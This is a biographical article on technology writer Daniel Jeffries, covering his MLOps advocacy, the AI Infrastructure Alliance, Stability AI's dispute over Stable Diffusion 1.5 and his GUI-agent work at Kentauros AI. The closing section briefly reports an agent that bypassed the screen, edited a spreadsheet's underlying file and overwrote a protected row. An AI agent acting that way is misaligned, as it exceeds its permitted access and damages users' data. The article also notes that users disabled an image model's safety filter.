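# Daniel Jeffries: technology writer, Stability AI executive and founder of the AI Infrastructure Alliance

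## Who is Daniel Jeffries, and what did he do before Stability AI?

Daniel Jeffries, who also writes as Dan Jeffries, is a technology writer and former systems engineer. He founded the AI Infrastructure Alliance, a non-profit group of companies that make software for machine learning. In 2022 he was an executive at Stability AI, the company that backed the image generator Stable Diffusion, and he later founded the agent company Kentauros AI. In his newsletter, Future History, he defends open-source AI and attacks predictions that AI will destroy humanity.

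Much of the record of his career comes from Jeffries himself, through his essays and the biographies he gives to conferences and podcasts. Book reviews, trade press and US government notices fill in some of the rest. The main dates are these:

- 1998: Jeffries starts working with Linux, as he recalls in his essay *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*. He later joins the software company Red Hat.
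- 2013: He publishes a science-fiction novel, *The Scorpion Game*.
- 2017: His tutorial series "Learning AI If You Suck at Math" is online by May.
- 2019: He joins the data-software company Pachyderm as chief technology evangelist, according to the notes for Planet Future's *AI Ethics*, a podcast episode with him as guest.
- February 2021: The AI Infrastructure Alliance launches with Jeffries as director.
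- 2022: He takes a post at Stability AI. In a speaker profile at Eventible he lists that job and the alliance job side by side.
- After Stability AI: He founds Kentauros AI and becomes its chief executive, according to his biography at TWIML AI, a machine-learning podcast.

Most of these jobs involved open source software, whose licence lets anyone read, use, change and share the source code. Machine learning complicates the idea because the code is only part of the system. A model learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights can run and alter the model straight away, while someone with only the code must first repeat the training, which can be very expensive. MLOps, short for machine-learning operations, covers the tools and practices for preparing data and for training, deploying and monitoring models.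 Jeffries spent about three years explaining and promoting MLOps software before the argument over who should have the weights became his main subject.

### Linux and Red Hat

When Jeffries looked for Linux work in 1998, recruiters told him that the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary version of the Unix operating system that was then dominant on servers. He replied that Solaris would not exist in ten years. Jeffries concedes that it still exists, but he notes that Oracle acquired it about a decade later in what he calls a fire sale, and he puts its current market share at 0.91%.

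He also worked as a systems administrator, repairing Windows servers at a time when nearly every desktop ran Windows. He says he made a very good living because the servers were unstable.

Red Hat, which built its business on Linux, had 1,400 employees when Jeffries arrived. He and his colleagues pitched Linux to older Unix administrators, who told them that nothing would ever displace Unix. In his telling, the administrators thought only proprietary systems were safe and saw Linux as a dangerous free-for-all for hobbyists. Jeffries now draws on the episode when he argues about AI, pointing out that Linux runs every major cloud service and almost every supercomputer. He is telling the story decades later to support an argument, and the administrators' side is missing, but Linux's success is not in doubt.

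Planet Future's hosts say Jeffries worked at Red Hat for more than a decade. According to the notes to the Machine Learning Engineered podcast episode *The Future of ML and AI Infrastructure and Ethics with Dan Jeffries*, he spent "many" of his two decades in software there. His exact duties at the company are less clear. In his later biographies he lists infrastructure engineering, evangelism, solutions architecture, marketing and management, but does not say which of these he did for which employer.

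### The novel, the maths series and the Bitcoin essays

According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *The Scorpion Game* was a quarter-finalist for the 2011 Amazon Breakthrough Novel Award, two years before it came out. The Goodreads entry for Jeffries (2013) dates the 425-page Kindle edition to 26 May 2013 and credits him with nine books. Kirkus Reviews, the American book-review magazine, dates the edition from CreateSpace, Amazon's self-publishing service, to 1 June 2013 and calls the book his debut.

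The story is set in the 25th century aboard a starship the size of a continent, where the rich live in floating mansions and the poor in rotting cities. People carry recorders that let them live again from stored data after death. Police detective Durante Hoskin hunts a killer who has found a way to murder the best-protected of the elite permanently, and who broadcasts his crimes to stir up revolt. Kirkus's reviewer found the killer's method too easy to guess but liked the book, calling it "a vigorous, visionary and steamy cybernoir crime story". The book's publicity announced a series called the Age of Transcendence. The novel's future is much grimmer than the one Jeffries forecasts in his essays, where widely shared intelligence makes most people better off.

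His non-fiction found readers on Medium, a blogging site. In the first part of the maths series, which the technology publication HackerNoon also carries, Jeffries recommends books for adults who gave up on mathematics at school and now find AI texts unreadable. The second part turns to practical projects. In a copy at Codementor (2017), posted on 17 May with links to seven instalments, he tells readers that "you don't actually need that much math to get started". He reasons that programmers already use curl, a tool for fetching web pages, without knowing how it works inside, and can treat AI libraries the same way. He was writing for developers and systems administrators, people with his own background.

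In his cryptocurrency essay *Why Everyone Missed the Most Important Invention in the Last 500 Years*, Jeffries says the invention is triple-entry accounting, which he credits to Yuji Ijiri, a professor who died in 2017. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction as both a debit and a credit, so each party has its own proof of what happened. The version of triple-entry accounting that cryptocurrency supporters have in mind adds a third record, sealed by cryptography on a shared ledger, that neither party can secretly alter. Jeffries repeated the case for a Swiss magazine in *Bitcoin and the Accounting Revolution that Shook the World*, where he presents Bitcoin as the first major innovation in accounting since the Renaissance.

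The history is less solid than he makes it sound. *Triple-Entry Bookkeeping*, a paper by Peter Schmidt and Vanja Vejzagić of RIT Croatia, traces the term and in its subtitle calls the idea "an ostentatious accounting novelty". In the 1980s, Ijiri proposed a third ledger entry for the momentum and force of a business, but it never caught on. Other writers revived the name in the early 2000s for a scheme based on cryptography, and blockchain advocates took it up about fifteen years later. Ijiri's invention and Bitcoin's ledger therefore have little in common beyond the name. A shared ledger can confirm that a payment took place, but it cannot show debts that nobody entered on it or correct a false valuation. It might not have exposed the billions in debt that Enron hid, which a 2021 CoinDesk article on the same theme offers as proof that double entry is failing.

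The figures for Jeffries's readership come from Jeffries himself. In his biography for the conference Rise of AI, he claims more than 50,000 followers on Medium and more than five million readers worldwide, and says he held the site's top writer's spot in AI, Bitcoin, cryptocurrency and economics more than 25 times. His TWIML AI biography, written after he had left Stability AI, repeats the same follower and reader totals, so they were not being kept up to date. At least one piece of evidence for the accounting essay's reach comes from someone else. On a podcast from the UCF College of Business in Florida, the host, Paul Jarley, recalled that a fellow dean had emailed him the piece. The head of the university's accounting school laughed when Jarley asked whether he had ever heard of triple-entry bookkeeping.

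### Pachyderm

Joe Doliner and Joey Zwicker founded Pachyderm in San Francisco in 2014. Programmers had long used Git, a system that records every change to their code and lets them return to any earlier version. Pachyderm let data scientists do the same with data.

Suppose a bottling plant trains a model on 10,000 photographs to spot cracked glass. A colleague then compresses the photographs to save space, someone else edits the training code, and the retrained model starts to miss hairline cracks. If the compressed files have replaced the originals, nobody can tell which change caused the problem. With versioned data, the team can look up the exact photographs used to train each model, train the new code on the old pictures and compare the results. Jeffries gave HostingAdvice, a trade website, a similar example in which an administrator shrinks a million video files and makes every earlier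 training run impossible to reproduce.

Pachyderm did this by taking snapshots of the data as it changed and tracking them alongside the code and the models. It also ran each processing step, such as cleaning audio or resizing images, in a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, could then do the work in parallel, whatever language the program used. Jeffries told HostingAdvice that the software company LogMeIn had cut the processing of one round of audio data from seven weeks to seven hours this way. In a case study, a LogMeIn manager spoke of going "from weeks to hours", which supports the scale of the claim. Pachyderm gave away a community edition and sold an enterprise one.

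A technology evangelist explains and promotes a company's products through writing, talks and community work. Jeffries gave interviews, hosted webinars and wrote essays. He also promoted partnerships with the makers of related tools such as Seldon, which deploys trained models. Through those partnerships, he began to form a theory of how the whole market would develop.

### The canonical stack

A stack is a set of programs that work together, each handling one layer of a job. Jeffries uses "canonical stack" to mean the default that most teams choose when they start something new. His model is LAMP, named after the Linux operating system, the Apache web server, the MySQL database and the PHP programming language, which together powered many early websites. According to the notes for a podcast interview with him on Podbean, he hopes AI will become a commodity, as boring as LAMP.

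He set out the reasoning in a webinar for Pachyderm, *The Rapid Evolution of the Canonical Stack for Machine Learning*, and in an essay, *The AI Infrastructure Alliance and the Evolution of the Canonical Stack* (2021). Google, Uber, Lyft and Amazon wrote their own machine-learning platforms because nobody sold what they needed. Jeffries reckons a technology giant can spend $500 million on such a project, but other companies can't, so they need ready-made parts. Similarly, the 35 engineers who built WhatsApp could reach 400 million people because the interface components, security standards and messaging protocols already existed.

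He argues that older software tools do not fill the gap, because machine learning uses data differently. A programmer who writes a login page decides every step by hand and touches the data once or twice, to check a username and password. Nobody can write out the rules for recognising a cat, so the machine has to learn them from examples, and the work centres on collecting, cleaning, labelling and versioning those examples. By his rule of thumb, teams spend 80% of their time on these early stages, while 80% of the tools serve the later ones, where habits from ordinary programming carry over.

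Buyers also struggled to work out what the tools did. Jeffries blamed what he calls the NASCAR slide, a chart that sorts hundreds of company logos into boxes, like the sponsors' badges on a racing driver's overalls. Most products do several jobs, so sorting them this way is misleading. He and his colleagues drew a general diagram of a machine-learning system and coloured in the parts that each product covered, dark for full support and pale for partial. A team could combine several products on one diagram to see whether they left any gaps. He wrote that one such combination, Pachyderm, Algorithmia, ClearML and Tecton (PACT), covered 90% of what any enterprise needs when the monitoring company Fiddler was added.

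Jeffries worked for Pachyderm when he made that recommendation, and his argument favours the company throughout. Pachyderm's business was in the neglected early stages. He criticised a widely copied Google diagram for leaving out a layer for storing and versioning data, which is what Pachyderm sold. That criticism is fair, because Google's engineers could take a company-wide file system for granted, while most companies have a jumble of databases with different access rules. He was open about holding both jobs, but his ranking of products still reflects a vendor's interests.

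Jeffries also uses "canonical" loosely. In the webinar it means the stack that everyone turns to, but in the 2021 essay he tells readers to expect "multiple competing stacks". He reconciles the two by explaining that many firms appear at once, then some fail, others merge, and buyers settle on what works. He argues that open systems look rougher at first but then overtake proprietary ones, as Kubernetes did when the software company VMware gave up its own rival product and adopted it. He expected Amazon to replace parts of its machine-learning service in the same way. He told HostingAdvice that three or four tools would make up the standard set within three to five years.

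### The AI Infrastructure Alliance

Jeffries wanted an organisation that would speed up this process. The alliance launched in February 2021, after more than a year of conversations among small AI companies. He described it to VentureBeat as a "rebel alliance against the empire", meaning the big cloud providers, which he accused of building infrastructure to lock customers in. BigDATAwire's *AI Infrastructure Gets a Stack* (2021) reported 25 charter members. The launch announcement on Business Wire named Pachyderm, Seldon, Determined AI, Algorithmia, Tecton and ClearML among them. The alliance planned to start with small partnerships between developers, joint documentation and software for testing whether members' products worked together.

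Jeffries opposed having a committee dictate a standard. He used a well-known open-source comparison, preferring a bazaar, where traders try their own combinations, to a cathedral, which an architect plans from the top. The alliance would look for "glue" software to connect its members' products and avoid duplicating what they already sold. In July 2021 he said the alliance had more than 50 companies and communities, forecast 200 within a few years and planned to turn it into a foundation.

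Jeffries told VentureBeat that the canonical stack would not cover how to remove bias from algorithms before companies deploy them. He had worked on ethics separately since 2019, as director of a Practical AI Ethics programme with 2b AHEAD, a German futures-research company. On the Planet Future podcast, he and Jan Berger, 2b AHEAD's chief executive, discussed systems already in use whose malfunctions had harmed people, rather than the moral dilemmas that public discussion tends to dwell on, such as whom a self-driving car should spare. They proposed that companies treat ethics as a practical problem to work through. Jeffries took the same approach in a talk listed on Meetup, "Practical AI Ethics; An MLOps Perspective", about the difficulty of defining ethics inside a large company and then putting it into effect. The alliance later took up ethics too, according to Contenda, a startup that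 joined it, which wrote that the alliance "defines practical AI ethics frameworks for its members". Neither the podcast notes nor the talk listing sets out a procedure for companies to follow.

By January 2022 the alliance had become a corporation, and it registered with the US government under a law for companies that cooperate on research and standards. Competitors who work together risk antitrust suits, and registration limits what a winning plaintiff can collect to the actual damage, instead of the usual three times that amount. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2022) lists 13 parties, far fewer than the 50 or more that Jeffries had counted six months earlier. He may have included companies that took part without formally signing up.

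The alliance mostly produced information. It drew a landscape chart meant to replace the NASCAR slide, held online events and published long reports. Jeffries promoted a survey of the whole market in a talk, *The ultimate guide to AI infrastructure in 2022*. Another report, "Enterprise Generative AI Adoption", published in October 2023, covered large language models and agents. For that report, the alliance surveyed more than 1,000 companies with revenue above $1 billion, according to a summary by CFTE, a training company. By then ChatGPT had arrived, and many companies could rent a finished model instead of training their own. So the market that the canonical stack was supposed to organise had changed before any default emerged.

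The alliance's own finances are unclear. The $200 million cited in launch coverage and the almost $1 billion Jeffries later mentioned were venture capital raised by its member companies, not the alliance's budget.

Its formal membership has since collapsed. In October 2023 it was still adding parties, including Colorado College and the German software company deepset, according to a Department of Justice (2023) notice under the same law. After the next filing, in December 2024, the Department of Justice (2025) listed 42 withdrawals. Nvidia, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Seldon, Pachyderm and everyone who had joined in the previous filing had withdrawn, as had 11 of the 13 original parties. Jeffries had warned at the launch that some members would disappear or "fold into whoever the eventual winner is", and by the 2024 filing Hewlett Packard Enterprise had acquired Pachyderm.

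Leaving a registered venture is a legal step, and the alliance could carry on without the venture as a looser community. In May 2026, AI Magazine (2026) listed it among the top ten AI associations, with Jeffries as managing director, and described its work as mapping the field and sharing knowledge. The magazine gave no revenue or staff figures. An unofficial copy of the alliance's home page lists three or four major events a year, but the latest date on the page is for the October 2023 report. There is little sign that the alliance has done much since 2024.

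## What was his role at Stability AI, and what happened over Stable Diffusion 1.5?

Jeffries gives his title at Stability AI as Chief Intelligence Officer, but news coverage in October 2022 called him the Chief Information Officer. Both titles shorten to "CIO", which probably explains the confusion. An early biography page, TWIML's *Dan Jeffries*, uses the full title under his photograph and "CIO" in the text below. A chief information officer usually runs a company's internal computer systems. "Chief intelligence officer" has no settled meaning, and Jeffries does not explain it in his biographies.

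Jeffries held the post by October 2022, when he defended Stability AI in an essay. He had left by the time of his later TWIML AI biography, which calls him the company's former Chief Intelligence Officer. Neither biography gives the month he joined or left, and his Eventible profile doesn't either.

His known work for the company was speaking on its behalf. He wrote the essay and discussed the uses and ethics of AI art with Joey Korenman in *AI*, a podcast episode from the animation school School of Motion. There is no public evidence that he trained models, set release dates or took part in the company's dispute with Runway, the AI company that published Stable Diffusion 1.5.

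### Who made Stable Diffusion

Stability AI supplied computing power and publicity for Stable Diffusion, but the research began elsewhere. In December 2021 Robin Rombach, of a computer-vision group called CompVis at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), Patrick Esser of Runway and their colleagues published a paper on a method called latent diffusion. A diffusion model starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step to produce a picture that fits the user's text. Earlier models worked directly on the pixels, whereas latent diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. This takes much less computing power, so Stable Diffusion could produce a picture in a few seconds on an ordinary gaming computer.

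The most detailed account of who did what comes from a lawsuit that the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI over the use of its photographs. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court judge Joanna Smith went through the emails and chat messages from 2022. CompVis had published a latent diffusion model in December 2021 and an improved one the following April, and both sides agreed that Stability AI had no responsibility for that model. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, then agreed to give Rombach and another CompVis researcher access to computers that the company rented from Amazon.

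Mostaque later said the training took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 processors, at $4 an hour, according to imaginAIry's lightly edited transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. That comes to about $600,000, a large sum for a university group.

Stability AI acknowledged at the time that others had led the work. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which offered the model to researchers on 10 August 2022, credited Esser and Rombach. Versions 1.1 to 1.4 reached the public around 22 August through CompVis's own pages on the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The licence listed the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors".

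In private, Mostaque was already talking as if the model belonged to his company. In June he had asked a possible backer to support "our cutting edge open image model". Two days before the announcement, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, pointed out in a group chat that the free model and Stability AI's commercial service had the same name. He warned that if someone removed the free model's safeguards and made something horrible with it, the company would struggle to explain the difference. He suggested giving the academic model another name, but both were released as Stable Diffusion.

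Smith read the "our" and "we" in Mostaque's messages as the language of collaborators. She found that Stability AI had helped develop the model and had publicised the launch, but was not directly liable for the versions on CompVis's pages. She did not decide who owned version 1.5, because Getty had dropped that version from its case, and she mentioned it only in passing as an "unofficial" release.

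By late 2022 the model's two lead researchers were also at different companies. Rombach joined Stability AI as head of research that autumn, while Esser was at Runway. Neither company had made the model alone, and each could point to one of its lead researchers.

### The dispute over version 1.5

When Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion in August, it promised to keep releasing improved versions. By mid-October, Mostaque was telling the press that DreamStudio, the company's website for making pictures with the model, had more than 1.5 million users. Users were pressing him to release version 1.5.

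In the question-and-answer session, which evidently took place that October, he called the new version an improvement over 1.4 but not a big one. He gave three reasons for the delay. The developers had asked for more time to work out how to release image models responsibly, given what he called "edge cases of danger". The company was also taking over the project's online home from CompVis and had hired lawyers to make sure it did so properly. The third reason was political pressure. Mostaque said that Anna Eshoo, a US congresswoman from California, had attacked the company directly and wanted the government to treat its model as dual-use technology, meaning technology with both military and civilian uses. This is his description of her position, and he had an interest in making the threat sound serious.

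Someone also asked what would stop Stability AI from closing its models once it had benefited from the community's work, as many people felt OpenAI had done. Mostaque replied that Stability AI's developers had a contractual right to release any model they worked on, so "legally, we can't stop them."

Runway then published the version 1.5 weights on Hugging Face. LLM Reference's *Stable Diffusion 1.5*, an entry in a model directory, dates the release to 20 October 2022. The entry is a weak source for the exact day because it credits the model to Stability AI without mentioning Runway's part, but the High Court judgment also places the release in or around October.

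Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down. Hugging Face employee julien-c made the request public in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread attached to the model. According to the post, Stability AI had called the publication "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face did not know what agreements existed between the two companies and was still waiting for a formal legal request. Meanwhile, it marked the ownership as disputed and asked both sides to explain themselves, preferably in public.

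Runway's chief executive, Cristobal Valenzuela, replied in the thread as "Cris". His Hugging Face profile page, *Cristobal Valenzuela*, confirms that he was active on the site. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of the latent diffusion research that Runway had helped to create, and noted that the model had an open licence. He denied any breach of intellectual property and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". The word "donation" mattered because a donor does not normally own what the recipient makes with the gift.

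An anonymous commenter explained the licence argument in more detail. By this account, the developers made version 1.5 by further training version 1.2, which they had built on 1.1. The licence on those earlier versions defined any such model as a derivative and gave everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to copy and distribute the original and its derivatives. On this argument, Runway could not have stolen version 1.5 because everyone already had permission to share it.

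This helps Runway's case but doesn't settle the matter. The terms the commenter quoted allow people to distribute derivatives but don't require it, and they wouldn't rule out a separate agreement in which Runway had promised to wait. Some users suspected there was such an agreement. Others replied that Stability AI had paid for the training and mistaken that for ownership.

Stability AI's legal team withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the case. This apparently happened within about a day, because someone writing after the reversal still described Runway as releasing the model "today". Stability AI gave no reason in the thread. One well-informed commenter guessed that it had misunderstood the licence or mistaken the file for a different model, and then realised how bad the publicity would be.

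### Jeffries's defence of the delay

That month Jeffries set out the company's position in an essay, *Why the Future of Open Source AI is So Much Bigger Than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Why It Matters to You*. He wrote that regulators and the public had asked Stability AI to do more to stop people from using its model to break the law or hurt others. The company therefore planned to form an open-source committee to decide questions such as how to clean the training data and when to release a model. The company also planned to offer a $200,000 prize for work on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of real people. He warned that open-source AI might cease to exist if developers ignored reasonable criticism.

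The critics he had in mind already had examples from the first Stable Diffusion model. Its weights reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan before their release date, and users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with them, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems. Mostaque said the weights had leaked after the company shared them with academics.

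Jeffries's warning was mainly about politics. If the public came to link open models with abuse, legislators might ban them, which would hurt even harmless projects. On this view, a short delay could be worthwhile even if version 1.5 was barely more dangerous than 1.4, because it would show that open developers could restrain themselves. The proposal is in some tension with his work at the AI Infrastructure Alliance, where he had opposed letting a committee dictate standards. He might have answered that choosing software tools is different from deciding whether to release a model, since a company can replace a bad tool but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

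Most users in the Hugging Face thread did not accept the case for holding back. Their main objection was that version 1.4 was already public, so anyone who wanted to make celebrity pornography could use that, and people had quickly learned to switch off its filter for sexual images. One user argued that a restricted new version would only keep people on the old one, splitting the community without preventing any abuse. He wanted the authorities to detect and prosecute harmful uses instead. Another compared the company's caution to asking Adobe to build a deepfake detector into Photoshop. A third recalled that OpenAI had held back its largest GPT-2 language model in 2019 over similar fears, until someone else reproduced it.

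Mostaque had conceded much of this himself. In the session where he defended the delay, he said that these models were "quite easy to train" and that users could put back whatever the company left out of the data. Given these points and his remark that 1.5 was only a modest improvement, there is little reason to think that withholding it would have directly prevented much harm.

The political half of the argument is harder to judge. At least one commenter agreed with it, saying Runway might have destroyed any chance of open-source AI while Congress was deciding whether the model was a security risk. That did not happen in the short run, and Stability AI published another open model about a month later. But that model came with new restrictions, so the company had not ignored its critics, and no one knows what would have happened if it had.

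### Version 2.0 and the criticism that followed

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022. Its developers trained it from scratch, replacing the component that interprets the user's text and assembling a new set of training images. The company published the model on its own pages, and this time the licence listed Stability AI as a copyright owner. Testifying to the US Senate for the company the following July, Brooks (2023) said it had taken over "the exclusive development" of Stable Diffusion in 2022. That describes version 2.0 well enough but leaves out how the project began and who published version 1.5.

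Version 2.0 also handled sexual images differently. Users of version 1.4 could turn off the filter without changing the model. For 2.0, the developers ran the training pictures through a detector that estimated how likely each one was to be unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed those above a strict limit of 0.1. A model trained on few nudes is bad at drawing them, and fixing that requires training it again on other pictures rather than changing a setting.

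Sexual images and pictures of celebrities both became harder to produce, Meyer (2022) reported in the Fortune article *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*. Many users considered the new version a step back despite its better technical quality, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*. In December the company released version 2.1, which changed the filter's settings.

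The filtering probably had other purposes besides preventing abuse. Mostaque had said in October that he wanted to allow anything legal, but that early versions often showed women topless when users had not asked for that. He saw this as a fault in the product because users were not getting what they wanted.

Jeffries deserves neither credit nor blame for any of this. Stability AI said in its announcement that Rombach was leading the work on its new models with Katherine Crowson, another of its researchers. The two plans that Jeffries did announce, a committee and a deepfake prize, seem to have come to little. There is no public sign of the committee's members or decisions, or of anyone winning the prize.

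Stability AI remained only partly committed to open weights. It published the weights for most of its next series, Stable Diffusion XL, during 2023, but customers could use Stable Diffusion 1.6, released that November, only through the company's servers.

Meanwhile, people kept using version 1.5. In August 2024 it had more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in a month, more than any other image generator on the site, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The article, by a group of AI safety experts, makes the opposite complaint to the one users made in 2022. It argues that companies had given abusers a tool for making sexual images of children, and that version 1.5 was especially implicated. It cites a study by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that collects reports of such material. The charity's researchers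 examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The study covered AI images in general, so it does not show how many came from version 1.5.

The training data was part of the problem. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection of links to web images from which developers had drawn the training data for every version of Stable Diffusion. The finding partly supports the users who had said delaying version 1.5 was pointless, since 1.4 drew on the same collection. But it also undermines their wider case for leaving the models alone, because it shows the developers should have checked the data more carefully before releasing anything.

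Version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face while the article's authors were asking about it. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which did not reply. The model was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of user-made adaptations. Stability AI told the authors it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. That was true, but the company had paid for the computing power to train it and had once tried to have it taken down, claiming it as its property.

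## What did he set out to build at Kentauros AI?

After Stability AI, Jeffries went from defending models to building products on top of them. Kentauros AI made AI agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. Its agents were GUI agents, which operate a computer through its graphical user interface, looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard as a person does. In principle, such an agent can use any program a person can, including an old database that can't be accessed any other way.

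The company's beginnings are obscure. Jeffries's biography at TWIML gives no founding date and names no co-founders or investors. The company was active by 26 July 2024, when the blog post *Robbie G2* (2024) introduced its second-generation agent. The installation instructions list the two first-generation agents, SurfPizza and SurfSlicer, under other developers' user names, so Jeffries had a team. He also said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had billions more in the bank than his company.

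### What the company released

Kentauros published its code as open source under the name AgentSea. The main piece was SurfKit, which SourceForge's *AgentSea vs surf* compares to Kubernetes, the container system that Pachyderm had relied on. A developer could use SurfKit to start a virtual desktop, put an agent on it, give it a task and watch what it did. Smaller libraries handled single jobs, such as tracking tasks or connecting an agent to a device. AgentSea's *A toolkit for building and sharing AI agents that operate on devices* also lists Skillpacks, a library for fine-tuning agents, or training them further on particular tasks.

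Robbie G2 ran on top of all this. Many web agents at the time used Playwright, a tool that controls a browser through code. Robbie worked from screenshots instead, so it could also use desktop programs. AgentSea's *Robbie G2* lists sending emails, searching for flights and checking Slack as possible uses, and the sample task in its instructions is to look up common varieties of French duck. Jeffries said that he was proud of Robbie G2 but that it was not ready for production.

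The company also released material for teaching models where to click. AgentSea's *WaveUI* collection includes a dataset of about 79,400 entries and two versions of PaliGemma, a small Google model, that the team fine-tuned on that data.

### What he means by an agent

Jeffries explained his thinking in a November talk for the MLOps Community, *Illogical Logic* (2024), and a month later in an interview with TWIML AI, *Why Agents Are Stupid & What We Can Do About It* (2024). In the talk, he defined a real agent as an AI system that can do complex, open-ended tasks in the real world. The harder version of such an agent can keep going for hours, days or weeks "with no unrecoverable errors, like a person".

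This definition rules out most of what companies were selling as agents. He said a chatbot that answers questions about a PDF and a script that collects data from a website are both useful, but neither has to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. The definition allows mistakes only if the agent can recover from them, so noticing that it has gone wrong matters as much as getting things right.

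He opened the talk by advising anyone who thought human-level AI was just around the corner to try building an agent.

### Big brain, little brain, tool brain

The three "brains" began as slang the team used to sort failures. A big-brain failure is a lapse in planning, abstraction or common sense. Jeffries liked an example from the book *A Brief History of Intelligence*, in which someone throws a baseball 100 feet overhead, then reaches up and jumps to catch it. A person knows the ball is out of reach, but Jeffries said GPT almost always had the thrower catch it.

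Little-brain failures involve small decisions made along the way. For someone buying a bottle of water, the big brain plans the trip to the shop, while the little brain picks the shortest queue and answers when the cashier offers a bag. The tool brain covers how precisely the tool, such as a hand, carries out the action. A person with a broken hand can know how to pick up a banana and still be unable to do it.

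For the next version, Robbie G3, the team turned these categories into a design with five parts:

- The strategist makes the overall plan, which is the big brain's job.
- The tactician works out the small steps, as the little brain does.
- The critic checks progress and interrupts if the agent is stuck in a loop or heading the wrong way.
- The translator turns an instruction such as "click the blue submit button" into screen coordinates, using the tool brain.
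- The arm moves the mouse or presses the keys.

A large general-purpose model did the main reasoning. Jeffries said this could be Claude, GPT-4o or the largest version of Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The large model presumably also acted as the tactician and the critic, since he did not name separate models for them. A smaller Molmo model found where to click, and two optical character recognition (OCR) programs read the text on the screen.

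The team used ordinary code for tasks the models did poorly. The large models could tell roughly where a button was but were bad at giving exact coordinates, so the team laid a numbered grid over the screenshot, asked the model which square contained the button, then zoomed in and asked again. This usually worked, but on calendars the grid's numbers covered the dates. The team switched to OCR, but even the best commercial programs missed two or three dates on a page. The programmers then wrote code that calculated the positions of the missing dates from those the OCR had found, for example by placing the 9th between the 8th and the 10th. A fixed rule does this correctly every time, while a learned model might not.

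The main argument against this approach is the "bitter lesson", the idea in AI research that systems which learn for themselves eventually beat those with human expertise built in. Jeffries accepted it and admitted that his own team was "guilty" of building in expertise. He argued that a small company cannot compete with the big laboratories on general intelligence, so it should write the special-purpose code it needs now and throw it away when a better model arrives. He compared new models to upgrades of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which everyone gets for free.

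### How a flight booking goes wrong

When Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Jeffries sent it to Google Flights. It got stuck on a European cookie notice because it did not scroll down to find the button. It then failed to reach Google Flights and went to Kayak, a rival site, where a Google login window covered part of the form and Claude could not get past it. Jeffries was "pretty happy" to see a much richer company facing the same problems as his own.

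Jeffries counted these as big-brain failures, and they were easy to see. A less obvious mistake could do more damage. If the agent gets past the pop-ups but clicks on the 28th instead of the 29th, it can compare fares, choose a sensible connection and fill in the passenger's name without another error, and still buy the wrong ticket. A chatbot user can usually correct a bad answer with one more question, but an agent builds each step on the last one. The critic should catch the wrong date if it compares the booking with the original request.

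Jeffries reported that the team's fine-tuned PaliGemma clicked correctly about 63% of the time, the small Molmo model about 83% and the large one about 90%. If a booking takes ten clicks, and the agent never notices a miss, the chance of getting all ten right is about 1% with PaliGemma and 35% with the large Molmo. Real agents can try again after a miss, so their chances are better than this, but the way errors compound explains why the team spent so much effort on clicking.

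Robbie also made mistakes that better clicking would not have prevented. After it had looked up English kings on Wikipedia about ten times without trouble, the team asked it about Edward the Confessor. The answer was in the first paragraph, but Robbie clicked the language button and tried to switch the page to English, which it was already in. It took about two minutes to return the answer.

The team tried to fix such habits with memory. A person could label a past run as a failure and add a note, such as an instruction to stop clicking the language button. Before a new task, Robbie G3 would retrieve five successes and five failures. Jeffries said this sometimes cut a task from 25 steps to eight but sometimes did not help. He expected fine-tuning on the same records to work better. He planned for G4 agents to share memories and for G5 agents to load skills for particular sites, such as Amazon.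 He also wanted agents to practise on copies of real websites through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

### Were agents still stupid in late 2026?

By then, agents were much better at operating a computer, but they still failed to finish most long tasks. Agent Community's *The Reliability Era Begins* (2026) reports that scores rose from 12% to 85% on OSWorld, a test made up of tasks on a real desktop that typically take a person about two minutes. The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators then built a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In June the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them, at about $72 per task.

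Newer models soon did much better. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has a strict completion rate of 41.7%. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, so the two results are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6%, which includes credit for partly finished tasks. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

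Jeffries's diagnosis of the tool brain is now his most dated. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents rarely failed at basic clicking or coding. The Claude models worked directly from screenshots and didn't need a numbered grid. Many agents now avoid the screen when they can. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, but this sometimes backfired. In one case, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a later system tested on the same tasks, also combines mouse clicks with typed commands. Jeffries had expected general models to take over this kind of work, and he said in the talk that they were already clicking more accurately.

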